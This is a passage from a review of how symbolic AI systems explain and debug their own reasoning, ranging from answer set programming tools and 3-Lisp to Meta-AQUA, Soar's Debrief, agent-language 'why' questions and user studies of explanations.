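Eiter and colleagues describe a method for explaining why one thing is in the answer set *rather than* another. It looks for a similar program in which the other thing holds. Suppose the manager adds a rule that no musician may be older than 21. The donkey can no longer be a musician, and a user asks why the manager sells it instead. The explanation includes the rules about selling and old age, and the fact that the donkey could be a musician if the age limit were removed. The method thus tests how changing the rules would change the outcome, which no tree for a single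 answer set does.

Other questions can't be answered with a tree. If the rules contradict each other, there is no answer set to explain, so a debugger such as DWASP looks for a minimal group of rules that can't all hold. When a program ranks its answer sets by penalty, users may want to know why the top-ranked one is best. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed for that question, although it can be recast as why no answer set has a lower penalty.

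### Execution, proof and support

The three kinds of output differ in what they report:

| | Where it comes from | Failed attempts | Reasons for absent statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog trace | Steps printed as they happen | Included | Only that a call failed |
| s(CASP) tree | The successful path of the search | Left out | Included |
| xclingo tree | The rules and the finished answer set | Left out | Left out |

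A Prolog trace records a program's execution, while an xclingo tree shows which rules and facts support a conclusion but not how the solver found it. The tree would be the same whether the solver guessed early that the donkey was not a musician or reached that point after a hundred conflicts. In this respect it resembles the reconstructed explanations of expert systems, but xclingo builds it from the program's own rules rather than from a separate body of knowledge. Cabalar and Muñiz proved that each tree is a valid derivation.

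s(CASP) falls between the two. Its tree is a by-product of the search, so it does report steps that the system took, but only those on the path that succeeded. Someone debugging a slow program would miss the dead ends, while someone checking a treatment would probably be glad not to see them.

### Speed and recent uses

Starting the search from a query can save a lot of time. Arias and colleagues tested a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. Producing a justification made s(CASP) at most 15% slower than its usual 0.34 seconds. For the same query, s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds in all, and the first version of xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds. The program had 1,024 answer sets, which differed in treatments unrelated to the query. xclingo went through all of them, while s(CASP) built only the part of one that it needed, so the gap reflects how much each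 tool had to explain as well as its speed.

In *XAI-LAW*, a system for Italian criminal law, xclingo's second version took an average of 0.078 seconds per explanation over 30 test cases, compared with 1.65 seconds for xASP, a tool that draws its explanations as graphs (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026). Dovier and colleagues decided against s(CASP), arguing that searching from a question scales poorly and can return an answer even when the program as a whole is contradictory. Arias and colleagues describe a partial safeguard, in which the compiler finds rules that directly contradict themselves and checks them on every query.

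XAI-LAW makes good use of multiple answer sets. Whether a theft counts as snatching or robbery can depend on how closely the object was attached to the victim, which the law doesn't define. The program treats the degree of attachment as a free choice, so a judge gets one answer set for each degree. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, someone can add that as a constraint to remove the answer sets that conflict with it. The system also marks any conclusion that relies on a rule learned from earlier judgments, because in Italy these are only suggestions.

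One of its printed explanations, slightly shortened, concerns an assault:

```
Carlo caused injuries to Beatrice
├── Carlo caused Beatrice to suffer a skin lesion
│   └── Carlo caused the lesion
└── Carlo intended to harm Beatrice
```

The rule behind the second line also requires the lesion to count as an illness. The printed tree doesn't show this, although the program has a label for it. Lawyers may well want to see that step, because Italian courts disagree about such classifications. In 2008 the country's highest criminal court treated neck pain as an illness, and in 2022 a court in Bari held that it was only pain. XAI-LAW flags that conflict as a contradiction, since the classification decides whether the crime is personal injury.

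*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) found in a study of 99 people that shorter trees can still help readers. Participants saw two examples of a flower, mushroom or cactus with an explanation based on xclingo's output, then classified six new ones without help. Some explanations grouped details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud" for a habitat. Others removed details that made no difference, and a fourth group saw explanations with both changes.

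Grouping improved accuracy, but removal alone had no significant effect on it. People who saw both grouping and removal answered faster than those who saw only grouping, which suggests that removal saves time. None of the changes significantly affected confidence. The evidence is fairly weak, because the overall effect on accuracy barely reached significance (*p* = 0.049) and the groups ranged from 15 to 44 people.

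Removing details also has a risk that the study couldn't measure. Saribatur and colleagues count a detail as irrelevant if omitting it doesn't change the results for a chosen set of cases. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. All the flowers in the set have spiky leaves, so the shortened explanation doesn't mention them. A reader who then meets a flower with smooth leaves would wrongly expect it to have a scent.

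## 3-Lisp and Meta-AQUA: programs that reason about their own reasoning

Most of the records described so far were for people to read. A Prolog program, for example, gives the same answers whether or not anyone is tracing it. HACKER and EL used their own records to decide what to do next, but each could examine only what its designers had prepared for one kind of job. In the early 1980s Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language in which any program could examine and alter the process running it. In the 1990s Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram built Meta-AQUA, a program that read stories, diagnosed its own misunderstandings and decided what to learn from them.

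### A procedure that receives the rest of the program

An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. In most languages, a program can't examine the interpreter running it. In his MIT thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) lists some of the information a program can't get, such as how long work on the current problem has been under way and what led the interpreter to start the current procedure. Interlisp and a few other languages gave programs access to the internals of a particular implementation, but Smith objected that programs using this access wouldn't work on other implementations.

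3-Lisp provides access through *reflective procedures*. An ordinary procedure receives the values of its arguments, while a reflective one receives three pieces of data:

- the *expression*, here the arguments as the programmer wrote them, before the interpreter has worked out their values
- the *environment*, a list of variables and their current values
- the *continuation*, which is the rest of the computation, packaged as a procedure that accepts a result and carries on from there

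One of Smith's shortest examples is a procedure called THREE:

```
(DEFINE THREE
  (LAMBDA REFLECT [ARGS ENV CONT]
    (CONT '3)))

(+ 2 (THREE))             gives 5
(THREE (PRINT 'HELLO))    gives 3 and prints nothing
```

When the interpreter reaches `(THREE)` in the sum, the remaining work is to add the result to 2. The interpreter passes that work to THREE under the name CONT. THREE calls CONT with the numeral 3, and the addition resumes. In the last line, THREE receives the print instruction only as text and does not run it, so HELLO never appears.

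Other reflective procedures use the environment or discard the continuation. VARIABLE takes the name of a variable, looks it up in ENV and passes the value to CONT. QUIT never calls CONT, so if a program calls QUIT between its instructions to print HELLO and THERE, it prints only HELLO.

A reflective procedure runs one level above the program that called it and has its own variables, so its ENV can't collide with a variable of the same name in that program. Another reflective procedure can examine this level from one level higher, and so on without limit. Smith describes 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of processes, each running the one below it, and shows that a finite machine can implement it.

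### What the causal link guarantees

Any general-purpose computer can simulate itself, but the simulation need not affect what the computer does. Smith wanted a system whose self-description was *causally connected* to its behavior, meaning that the behavior informs the description and changes to the description alter the behavior. He illustrates this with a fall from a canoe. Suppose he works out afterwards that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy. The lesson is useless if he makes the same mistake next time, and he couldn't have worked it out if he had forgotten what he was doing before he capsized.

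3-Lisp meets both conditions. ENV and CONT describe the computation in progress when the program called the reflective procedure. If the procedure passes a different result to CONT, the computation continues with that result. TEIRESIAS had no such link to MYCIN's search, so its programmers had to keep its explanation code up to date by hand.

The description leaves out steps that have finished, because a continuation, like a call stack, contains only the work still to be done. It also reflects one theory of how Lisp works. Smith points out that other theories don't use environments, and a language built on one of those would give its programs different objects to examine.

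A more serious gap, which Smith and des Rivières (1983) acknowledge in the *3-LISP Reference Manual*, is that a reflecting program gets no description of what the program below it was trying to do. In the example, it can find that CONT will add 2 to whatever it receives, but not whether the total is a drug dose or a football score. They also call the access too fine-grained, because a program trying to identify the general method in use has to sift through details of spelling and syntax. HACKER could get the purpose of each step from its comments, but only because Sussman or HACKER itself had written them.

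Smith had 3-Lisp running within a few weeks, then spent the rest of the year working out how to explain its design in plain English. His theory of what its symbols stood for was at first only tacit. He concluded that the principles that make a program coherent are often not written anywhere in it, so a reflective procedure couldn't find them.

Doyle had proposed a design in 1980 that did include purposes. His program would treat reasoning as a kind of action, so it could decide which inference to make in the same way as it decided what else to do. It would describe its beliefs, desires, intentions, actions and skills in a single language, and weigh arguments for and against its options. A user could then ask about the intention behind a step as well as the step itself. Because the program would also use these descriptions to choose its actions, explanations drawn from them should have high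 fidelity, like those NEOMYCIN drew from its metarules. Doyle warned that his techniques seemed to need unusually large amounts of time, storage and notation, and argued that builders of intelligent machines would have to accept this.

### The dog that barked at a vase

Meta-AQUA examines its own reasoning for a narrower purpose, to learn from failed explanations. In *Introspective multistrategy learning*, Cox and Ram (1999) gave it stories from Tale-Spin, a program that simulates a few characters pursuing simple goals. Meta-AQUA skims routine events and tries to explain any that are odd or interesting. For each explanation, it records a trace of what prompted the attempt, which method it chose, the basis for that choice, and the result.

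The program then compares what it expected with what happened, and sorts any failure into one of five types:

| Type of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The program expected one outcome and got another |
| Impasse | It tried to find an explanation and couldn't, and the story later gave one |
| Surprise | It made no attempt, and the story later showed that it should have |
| False expectation | It expected something that never happened |
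| Unexpected success | It expected to fail but succeeded |

In one story, a police officer and his dog visit a house where Elvis, a musician, has hidden some marijuana. The dog sniffs a vase and barks at it. Meta-AQUA's stored knowledge includes the belief that dogs bark only at animate things, so the program generates the question of why this dog barked at a vase. The only explanation it retrieves from memory is that dogs bark when something threatens them. It hypothesizes that the vase threatened the dog, finds nothing to confirm this, and sets the question aside. The officer takes the marijuana from the vase and arrests Elvis. The story then states that the dog barks at the vase if it detects the drug, which contradicts the hypothesis.

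Meta-AQUA stops reading and uses the type of failure to look up a stored pattern that might explain it. The pattern it finds describes a common mistake in learning a new concept, in which a program meets an unfamiliar case, doesn't know the right explanation, and applies a familiar one instead. The program matches this pattern to its trace and checks that the events in the pattern did occur. If they hadn't, it would have tried another pattern. The match identifies three faults, and each leads to a *learning goal*, a change the program wants to make to its own knowledge:

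| Fault | Learning goal | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It believes that dogs bark only at animate things | Reconcile this belief with the vase | Widen the definition to any physical object |
| It has no explanation involving drugs | Acquire the new explanation | Generalize from this vase to any container of contraband |
| It uses the threat explanation for any barking dog | Tell the two explanations apart | Store one under barking at animate things and the other under barking at containers |

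The program has to widen the definition of barking before it makes the second repair, which uses that definition. Cox and Ram use Nonlin, a general planning program, to order the repairs, and it arranges changes to memory just as it would arrange moves of blocks. They compare this ordering problem to that of the three-block tower that HACKER had to build.

In a later story, a dog barks at a refrigerator. Meta-AQUA does not flag this as an anomaly, and it predicts that the refrigerator contains contraband before the story mentions any.

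Meta-AQUA's diagnosis can also be wrong at first. In another story, the dog barks at a rug with marijuana under it. A rug is neither animate nor a container, so the program retrieves neither explanation. When it reads that the dog detected the drug, it concludes that it lacked this explanation and sets a goal to acquire it. The trace can't reveal this mistake, because it shows only that the memory search returned nothing, which would happen whether the explanation was missing or stored in the wrong place. The program finds the older explanation only when it tries to store the new one. It then merges the two, files the result under barking at possible hiding places, and changes its goal from acquiring knowledge to reorganizing it.

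### Testing the learning goals

Cox and Ram compared three versions of Meta-AQUA. The full version set learning goals and planned its repairs. A second version recorded the same kind of trace and made the same kind of diagnosis, but went straight from each fault to a repair and carried out the repairs in random order. The third version did not learn.

All three versions read the same 166 stories, divided into six sequences, and started each sequence with the same knowledge. A sequence ended when the computer ran out of memory. For each odd or interesting event, a version earned one point for asking a question, one for giving any answer, and one for an answer the researcher judged correct.

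| Run | Stories | Learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 106 | 98 | 43 |
| 3 | 28 | 120 | 102 | 60 |
| 4 | 24 | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 57 | 49 | 27 |
| 6 | 28 | 103 | 66 | 54 |
| Mean | 27.7 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 46.7 |

The full version scored highest in every run, but nearly two-thirds of its total lead over the random-order version came from runs 4 and 6. In run 4, which had the most interactions between repairs, the full version answered 25 questions correctly, compared with 7 for the random-order version and 1 for the version without learning. It also went through 8 rounds of learning, while the random-order version went through 26.

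Cox and Ram conclude that introspection is necessary for effective learning, but the experiment doesn't test this. Both learning versions examined their traces, so the difference between them shows the value of choosing and ordering the repairs. Measuring the value of the trace would require a version that learned without examining it. Cox and Ram also report that learning in random order can be worse than not learning at all. This is true of some individual stories, such as one in run 4 where the random version scored 6 points and the non-learning version 7, but the random version scored higher over every full run.

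### Debugging the planner instead of the plan

HACKER repaired its programs when they failed. In *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues argue that a system should also look for faults in its planner, because a repair there can improve every later plan. To do this, the system needs a model of how its planner works.

They demonstrate the idea in chess. Their program has *threat rules*, which describe the kinds of attack to look for, and *focus rules*, which limit where it looks after each move so that it doesn't have to search the whole board again. In one game, the opponent advances a pawn by one square, which opens a line for a bishop to attack the program's rook (a discovered attack). The program doesn't detect the threat, captures the pawn with a knight and loses the rook.

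It had predicted that capturing the pawn was worth more than blocking any threat. Like EL, it keeps support records, so it can trace the assumptions behind this prediction:

```
capturing the pawn is worth more than blocking any threat
└── there is no more important threat
    ├── the program has not detected one
    └── it detects every threat
        ├── it has a rule for every kind of threat
        └── it applies those rules in the right places
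            └── its focus rules select the right places
```

The loss of the rook shows that something in this chain is false, but not whether the program lacked a threat rule or looked in the wrong place. To find out, the program runs all its threat rules on the same position without the focus rules. This time it detects the bishop's attack, so the focus rules are at fault. It then learns a new focus rule, and Collins and colleagues report that it no longer falls for discovered attacks, whichever pieces are involved.

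This is a counterfactual test of the program's own machinery, and it gives better evidence than the support records alone. The test still depends on the model, since the program could distinguish between the two suspected rules only because its designers had described both kinds of rule and how they should work together.

### Where self-monitoring can fail

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, describe a general pattern for such systems that they call the *metacognitive loop*, in which a program notices that something is wrong, assesses the problem, and puts a solution in place. They propose it as a remedy for brittleness, the tendency of AI programs to break down in situations their designers didn't expect. But each of the three steps relies on the designers' choices.

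A program can miss a failure because its record has nothing to compare the result with. *A Functional Taxonomy of Abstract Plan Failures* (Owens, 1991) describes a robot vehicle that runs out of fuel because it can't find a supply it had expected to reach. Owens suggests that the robot should record the threats to its goals that it considered, how it settled conflicts between goals, and which decisions were close. If the robot had the goal of preserving fuel but no record of considering threats to it, the missing record points to the mistake. But if it never had the goal, it has no reason to look for such a record. Owens compares this second case to a driver who doesn't know that cars need gasoline and can't explain why the car has stopped.

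Tale-Spin helped Meta-AQUA detect its mistakes by putting the correct explanations into the stories. If the vase story had ended with the arrest, the program would have had no stated explanation to compare with its hypothesis.

Assessing a failure is difficult because many true explanations are useless. Owens (1990), in *Representing abstract plan failures*, gives the example of a robot that damages two chairs by carrying them through a narrow doorway together. The doorway was too narrow, but the robot can't widen it. It would learn more from the explanation that it hadn't allowed for its load when estimating its width. Owens proposes a library of failure patterns, each paired with suitable repairs, and takes many of the patterns from proverbs. The accident with the chairs fits "too many irons in the fire", which suggests doing fewer tasks at once and identifies the decision to combine them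 as the likely mistake. He admits that there is "no guarantee of accuracy", since combining tasks is usually a good idea and a robot can also become overloaded without having decided to combine anything.

Meta-AQUA depends on a library of this kind too. Cox and Ram list many possible causes of failure, including poor goals, flawed reasoning methods and misleading input, but the version they tested could diagnose only missing or incorrect knowledge and retrieval problems. If a failure had some other cause, the program might have found no pattern that fit, or accepted one that identified the wrong cause.

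Self-monitoring also takes a lot of computation, since the program must keep the trace, diagnose the failure and plan the repairs. Cox and Ram suggest using it mainly when the available learning methods can interfere with each other, and otherwise choosing a repair directly from the fault.

The final step in their algorithm is to check whether what the program learned is correct, for example by trying to disprove it. They had not implemented this step, so if a story had given a false reason for the dog's barking, Meta-AQUA would probably have generalized that reason and used it to explain why the next dog barked.

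## Debrief and its successors: agents that explain a finished mission

After a training mission, fighter pilots describe the engagement and explain their main decisions. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program from the University of Southern California that let simulated pilots do the same. Debrief recalled the situation in which the pilot made a decision and ran the pilot's rules on it again. It then changed the situation bit by bit to find out what the decision depended on. Debrief did this to answer a user's question, whereas the earlier chess program of Collins and colleagues had rerun its own reasoning to find a fault in itself.

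### Soar, its trace and its learned rules

Debrief and its simulated pilot, TacAir-Soar, both run on Soar, a system for building agents out of production rules. A Soar agent's rules propose *operators*, such as starting to use weapons, and help choose among them. The agent selects one, other rules carry it out, and the cycle repeats. If the rules don't determine the next step, the agent reaches an *impasse*, and Soar opens a subgoal to decide what to do. Soar can save the result of a subgoal as a new rule, a *chunk*, so the agent can act at once next time.

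Soar's *trace* command has levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the default, it prints only the agent's subgoals and the operators it selects, so it doesn't show which rules led to a decision. Rule firings appear at level 3, changes to working memory at level 4, and the rules' preferences for or against each operator at level 5.

Chunks, the rules Soar learns, make a trace shorter and less informative. The Soar manual page *Procedural Knowledge Learning* notes that learning can compress hundreds of rule firings into one. Afterward, even the most detailed trace shows only that one firing, because the intermediate steps no longer happen.

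Soar's *explain* command can recover the steps behind a chunk if the user had Soar record them during learning. The manual's example is a chunk for moving a robot gripper above a block, which replaces five rule firings. The user can open each firing and see where its conditions came from:

```
31  command the gripper to move above the block
├── 27  find the main state
└── 30  propose moving above the block
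    ├── 27  find the main state
    ├── 28  the current task is to pick up a block
    ├── 29  which block to pick up
    └── already known: the block is clear; the gripper
        is up, empty and not above that block
```

This is like a support record for a rule instead of a fact. It helps with debugging because a chunk can leave out part of the reasoning that made it correct. Suppose an agent's rules mark one operator as the worst option, to be tried only after all the others. If the result is right only because the other options have run out, a chunk learned from it may not include that condition. Soar can now trace some of these preferences and add them to the chunk.

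The explain command is for programmers. A running Soar agent can't read its own rules. Johnson says this restriction is deliberate and reflects how hard people find it to introspect on their own memory. Debrief therefore has to run the pilot's rules to find out what they do, much as MAX used its imaginary world to test whether one pyramid could support another.

### Why the pilot used its weapons

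In Johnson's example, the pilot is on patrol when its radar picks up an unknown aircraft, or *bogey*. A radar plane confirms that the bogey is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects the sentence "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation.

Debrief starts keeping a record when the mission begins. Its developers specify in advance which features of the pilot's state are relevant to explanations and which operators Debrief should be able to explain. Whenever the pilot applies one of those operators, Debrief stores the event and every feature that has changed since the previous event. For a typical mission, in which more than 6,000 rules fire, the record contains several hundred chunks.

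To explain the decision, Debrief does the following:

1. It rebuilds the pilot's state at that moment and disconnects the copy from the flight simulator. It then lets the pilot's rules choose an operator. They choose Employ-Weapons again, so the recalled situation is enough to produce the decision.
2. It removes one feature from the copy and repeats the choice. If the rules now choose a different action, the feature mattered.
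3. If that feature is an object, such as the bogey, Debrief tests each of the object's own features in the same way.
4. It also works out what the alternative action depended on.

The chunk that Soar learns in the first step contains five facts: the bogey was the main threat, the pilot had contact with it, the pilot knew it was hostile, the pilot had chosen a path for the intercept, and the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief can't read this chunk, but if a changed situation still has all five facts, the chunk fires and Debrief doesn't need to replay it. The analysis therefore takes only seven replays, two to establish that the bogey mattered and five to identify which of its features mattered.

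Debrief's answer includes the chosen path among its reasons and gives an alternative: under slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown closer to the bogey. A log of rule firings would contain the rule that selected the weapons, among thousands of others, but not this alternative. Like the greenhouse log, it also wouldn't show whether the choice depended on any one of the rule's conditions, which Debrief tests directly.

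The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief finds when the belief first appeared and which operator produced it, and tests what that operator depended on. In this case, it depended on the pilot knowing the bogey was hostile, having identified it electronically, and having confirmation from the radar plane.

Johnson compares Debrief's explanations to the reconstructed explanations of Wick and Thompson, which also don't list the steps the program took. But Debrief finds its reasons by experimenting with the pilot's own rules instead of drawing on a separate body of knowledge, so it is much less likely to give reasons the pilot never used.

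The experiments can still go wrong. Debrief saves the state only after the pilot has selected an operator, by which time the state may already have changed. It then has to combine the saved state with the previous one until the rules make the same choice again. When it deletes a belief, the pilot's rules often derive it again, and Debrief has to detect this. Because it removes features one at a time, it could miss two facts if either alone was sufficient for the decision.

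It can also miss a decision that depended on something being absent. If a pilot attacked because no friendly aircraft was nearby, for instance, there might be no feature to remove. Developers can avoid this by storing a value such as "unknown" for missing information.

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief, and Johnson reports that they found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behavior. They often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so he added the questions about beliefs. This suggests that users want to know the beliefs behind an action as well as its immediate reasons, but the evaluation was informal and Johnson gives no figures.

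### Adding explanations to finished simulations

Debrief depended on Soar's learning mechanism, so developers couldn't simply attach it to other simulations. In the 2000s, a group at the same university tried to add explanations to military simulations that ran on other software. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes work on Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which an army captain commands about 120 simulated soldiers. After a mission, the captain can replay it, click on any soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. The questions cover the platoon's mission, progress, organization, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition.

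The answers come from a log of shots, units and tasks, with thousands or tens of thousands of entries per mission. A platoon ordered to clear a building, for example, can report that the job has two parts, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, and that the first is under way. It can't explain why it has to secure the perimeter first, because the game's programmers encoded the order of the tasks but not the reason for it.

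An earlier version also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed those questions, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behavior that didn't follow US Army doctrine and that someone watching the soldiers wouldn't have noticed. Exposing such faults is one of the main reasons to have explanations, and removing the questions hid the faults again.

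Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, list the problems they ran into when they connected a new explanation system to this game and to OneSAF, a larger Army simulation. Much of the necessary information existed while the simulation was running but never reached the log:

| Missing information | Simulation | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
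| The captain's step-by-step plan | Full Spectrum Command | Changed the game's code to record it |
| A soldier's location between logged events | Full Spectrum Command | Usually could not recover it |
| The task a unit was carrying out | OneSAF | Noted the mission phases and their times by hand |
| Who had which role, such as throwing the grenade | OneSAF | Watched the run and entered the roles by hand |
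| Planned routes | Both | Left these questions unanswered |

The notes on OneSAF's mission phases were reliable only if the mission went to plan. If the enemy forced a unit to withdraw, the system could report the planned task instead of what the unit was doing. The roles also applied to only one run, so somebody would have to re-enter them for the next.

Extra detail in a log could mislead users too. In one sample, Full Spectrum Command created a task and updated it several times within 0.002 seconds. The program was only filling in the task's details, but a literal account would have made it seem that the soldier kept changing his mind.

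The system answered questions about who, what, where and when, but not why. Gomboc and colleagues give the example of a team that throws a grenade into a room before entering. The team does this to suppress enemy fire, but the simulation contained only a procedure in which the throw came before the entry, so more complete logging wouldn't have supplied the reason.

*Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) explains that the work needed to supply missing reasons for an agent's actions depends on how the simulation represents its behaviors. If it stores them as plans with goals, preconditions and effects, an explanation system can import them automatically. If it uses rules, someone first has to mark which conditions are real preconditions and which are bookkeeping, such as a check that stops a rule from firing twice. If the behaviors are ordinary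 program code, an expert has to write a separate description of them by hand and update it whenever the code changes.

They applied this to a simulation in which a student, playing an army captain, tries to persuade a doctor to move his clinic. The simulation already had a usable model of physical actions, such as treating patients, and importing it exposed some bugs. But hundreds of Soar rules controlled the conversation, and the team annotated only those about trust. They also wrote 110 questions in a formal notation, each with a database query to answer it.

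In the sample conversation, the captain admits that his unit is planning an attack, and the doctor refuses to move. Afterwards, the student asks the doctor why the negotiation failed, and the doctor says he no longer trusted the captain. The student asks a further question and learns that the captain had committed himself to an act the doctor didn't want. The system gets these reasons from the log and from English descriptions that the team attached to individual rules. Unlike Debrief, it doesn't rerun the doctor's reasoning without the captain's admission to check whether the negotiation would have succeeded.

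Even a limited "why" facility can save a lot of testing. Core and colleagues imagine a simulated rifleman that never checks its rules of engagement before firing. To find this flaw by observation alone, an observer would have to watch repeated runs until the rifleman fired when it shouldn't have. Asking why it took any single shot, even a permitted one, would reveal that the check wasn't part of its reasoning.

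### "Why?" questions for beliefs, goals and plans

Some agents have goals and reasons written into their code. A *belief-desire-intention* agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) proposed using this structure to answer programmers' questions about an agent's behavior. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, part of the documentation for GOAL, a language for such agents, makes a similar case on the grounds that people also explain their actions by citing beliefs and goals.

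*Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) gives exact rules for computing the answers in a version of AgentSpeak, another of these languages. Each AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When a goal comes up, the agent finds the plans whose trigger matches and whose condition holds, and tries them in the order the programmer wrote them until one succeeds. The trace records every step, whether it succeeded and what the agent believed, and groups the steps under the goals they served.

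The rules share the principle that an explanation of a step is an earlier point in the run where the program could have gone another way, which would have prevented the step. The answers usually give the nearest such points, and the programmer can ask "why?" again to go further back, as far as the initial goal.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you do this? | The goal came up, the plan's condition held, each earlier plan either didn't apply or had failed, and every previous step in the plan succeeded |
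| Why did you believe this? | It had been true since the start, or a particular step made it true, together with any part of it that already held |
| Why didn't you do that? | The plan containing that step didn't apply, or failed before reaching it, or an earlier plan succeeded first |
| Why didn't you believe that? | A particular step made it false, or a step that could have made it true never happened |

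Winikoff tests the rules on an agent that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block, in that order. These are its plans in simplified form:

```
1. all delivered:                        stop
2. B is the next color, not holding B:   go to B, pick it up
3. holding B, B is the next color:       take B to the drop zone
4. holding B, B is not the next color:   put B down
5. there is an unvisited room:           go there
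```

The agent delivers the red and yellow blocks and picks up a blue one, b3. It then goes to a second blue block, b2, and tries to pick that up too, which fails because it is already holding a block. After that it delivers b3 and finishes the job, so a check of the final result would find nothing wrong. The programmer investigates the failed pickup with four questions:

1. *Why did you try to pick up a block?* Plan 2 applied to b2, which was blue, the next color, and not in the agent's hand. Plan 1 didn't apply, and the agent had reached b2 successfully.
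2. *Why didn't you go to the drop zone instead?* The agent did go there, but later.
3. *Why did you believe the condition of plan 2?* It became true when the agent put down the yellow block. By then it already knew that b2 was blue, and it wasn't holding b2.
4. *Why did you believe you weren't holding b2?* That had been true since the start.

The last answer reveals the mistake. Plan 2 checks that the agent isn't holding *that* block, when it should check that the agent isn't holding *any* block. The trace shows that the condition was true, but the programmer has to recognize that it was the wrong one.

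A belief can also depend on everything that happened after it became true, since any of those steps might have gone differently and changed it. Winikoff deliberately leaves these steps out because they would clutter the answer. When a programmer asks why a belief is missing, many different steps could have produced it, and the system can only speculate about which one the programmer had in mind.

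His program was a prototype for a single agent, and he hadn't yet tested it with users. He expected large benefits because the Whyline, an earlier tool that answered similar questions about Alice and Java programs, had helped programmers find bugs faster.

Questions like these help once a programmer has noticed something odd. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, describe a way to find where an agent's behaviour began to differ from what a person expected. The agent has a trace of what happened, and the person has a trace of what they think should have happened. They take turns revealing parts of their traces until they find a difference or conclude that the traces agree.

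### The price of a complete recording

Answering any of these questions requires a trace of the run that went wrong. A programmer often can't get one by running the program again, because other agents and the environment may act at slightly different times and some choices are random. *Omniscient debugging* avoids this problem by recording a run in enough detail for the programmer to step backwards through it. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, report that existing tools for languages such as Java slowed programs down by a factor of 2 to 300. They expected tracing to slow agent programs less, because a trace can record beliefs, goals and decisions without the many small computations underneath.

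They tested this on four GOAL agents playing the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3. The table shows how many decision cycles the agents completed in a minute, averaged over ten runs, and how much storage their traces took up:

| What the trace records | Cycles, all four agents | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Incoming events only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| Events and changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
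| The same, plus positions in the code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Every state in full | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording only the incoming events added almost no overhead, but going back a single step then meant restarting the agent and replaying nearly the whole run. Replaying also works only if the agent makes the same choices when it receives the same events. Recording changes to the agent's state as well lets the debugger undo them one by one, so it can go from the end of a one-minute run to the beginning in about half a second. With code positions included, this reduced the number of cycles the agents completed by about 10%, compared with about 90% when every state was saved in full.

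A recorder that slows an agent down can change what the agent does, so it might hide the bug it is supposed to capture. To check, Koeman and colleagues ran students' programs for a block-delivery task like Winikoff's almost 23,000 times, with and without recording. Of these programs, 84 had one agent and 42 had three. Every failure found without recording also appeared with it, and recording made no significant difference to the number of runs needed to find the failures (*p* = 0.43).

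This is good evidence for the block task, which they describe as "rather static". It is weaker evidence for the shooting game, where a delay could matter more and they measured the slowdown but not its effect on failures.

The experiment also showed how hard it can be to reproduce failures. Every run with a single agent reproduced all the failures, but with three agents it took 11 runs on average to reproduce them all, and up to 300 in a few cases. The researchers excluded some extreme cases that took more than 500 runs.

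A full recording shows what happened, but answering a counterfactual question requires running something again. Debrief keeps this manageable by rerunning only one decision in a frozen copy of the situation. It can therefore determine whether the pilot would have flown closer to the bogey if one fact had been different, but not how the bogey would have responded or whether the mission would have succeeded.

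Even this short replay assumes that the pilot's rules have not changed since the mission. If the pilot has learned a new rule, or a programmer has corrected an old one, Debrief's first step would detect the change only if the pilot now chose a different action. If the new rules led to the same action for different reasons, the replay would succeed and Debrief would report the new reasons as the original ones.

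## Experiments with users: which explanations help

The Navy pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations helpful, but that evaluation was informal. Other researchers have surveyed users or run controlled experiments. Their studies measure whether explanations lead people to accept a program's advice more often, predict its behavior more accurately, or notice more of its mistakes. These three outcomes are easy to confuse, but a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others.

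### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors, from a random sample of 149. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages:

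| The program should... | Rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

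The physicians rated explanation highest and didn't insist that a program always be right. These preferences make sense if explanations help doctors catch the program's errors, but a questionnaire can't establish whether they do. Nearly half of the physicians had no experience with computers, so many were rating a kind of program they had never used.

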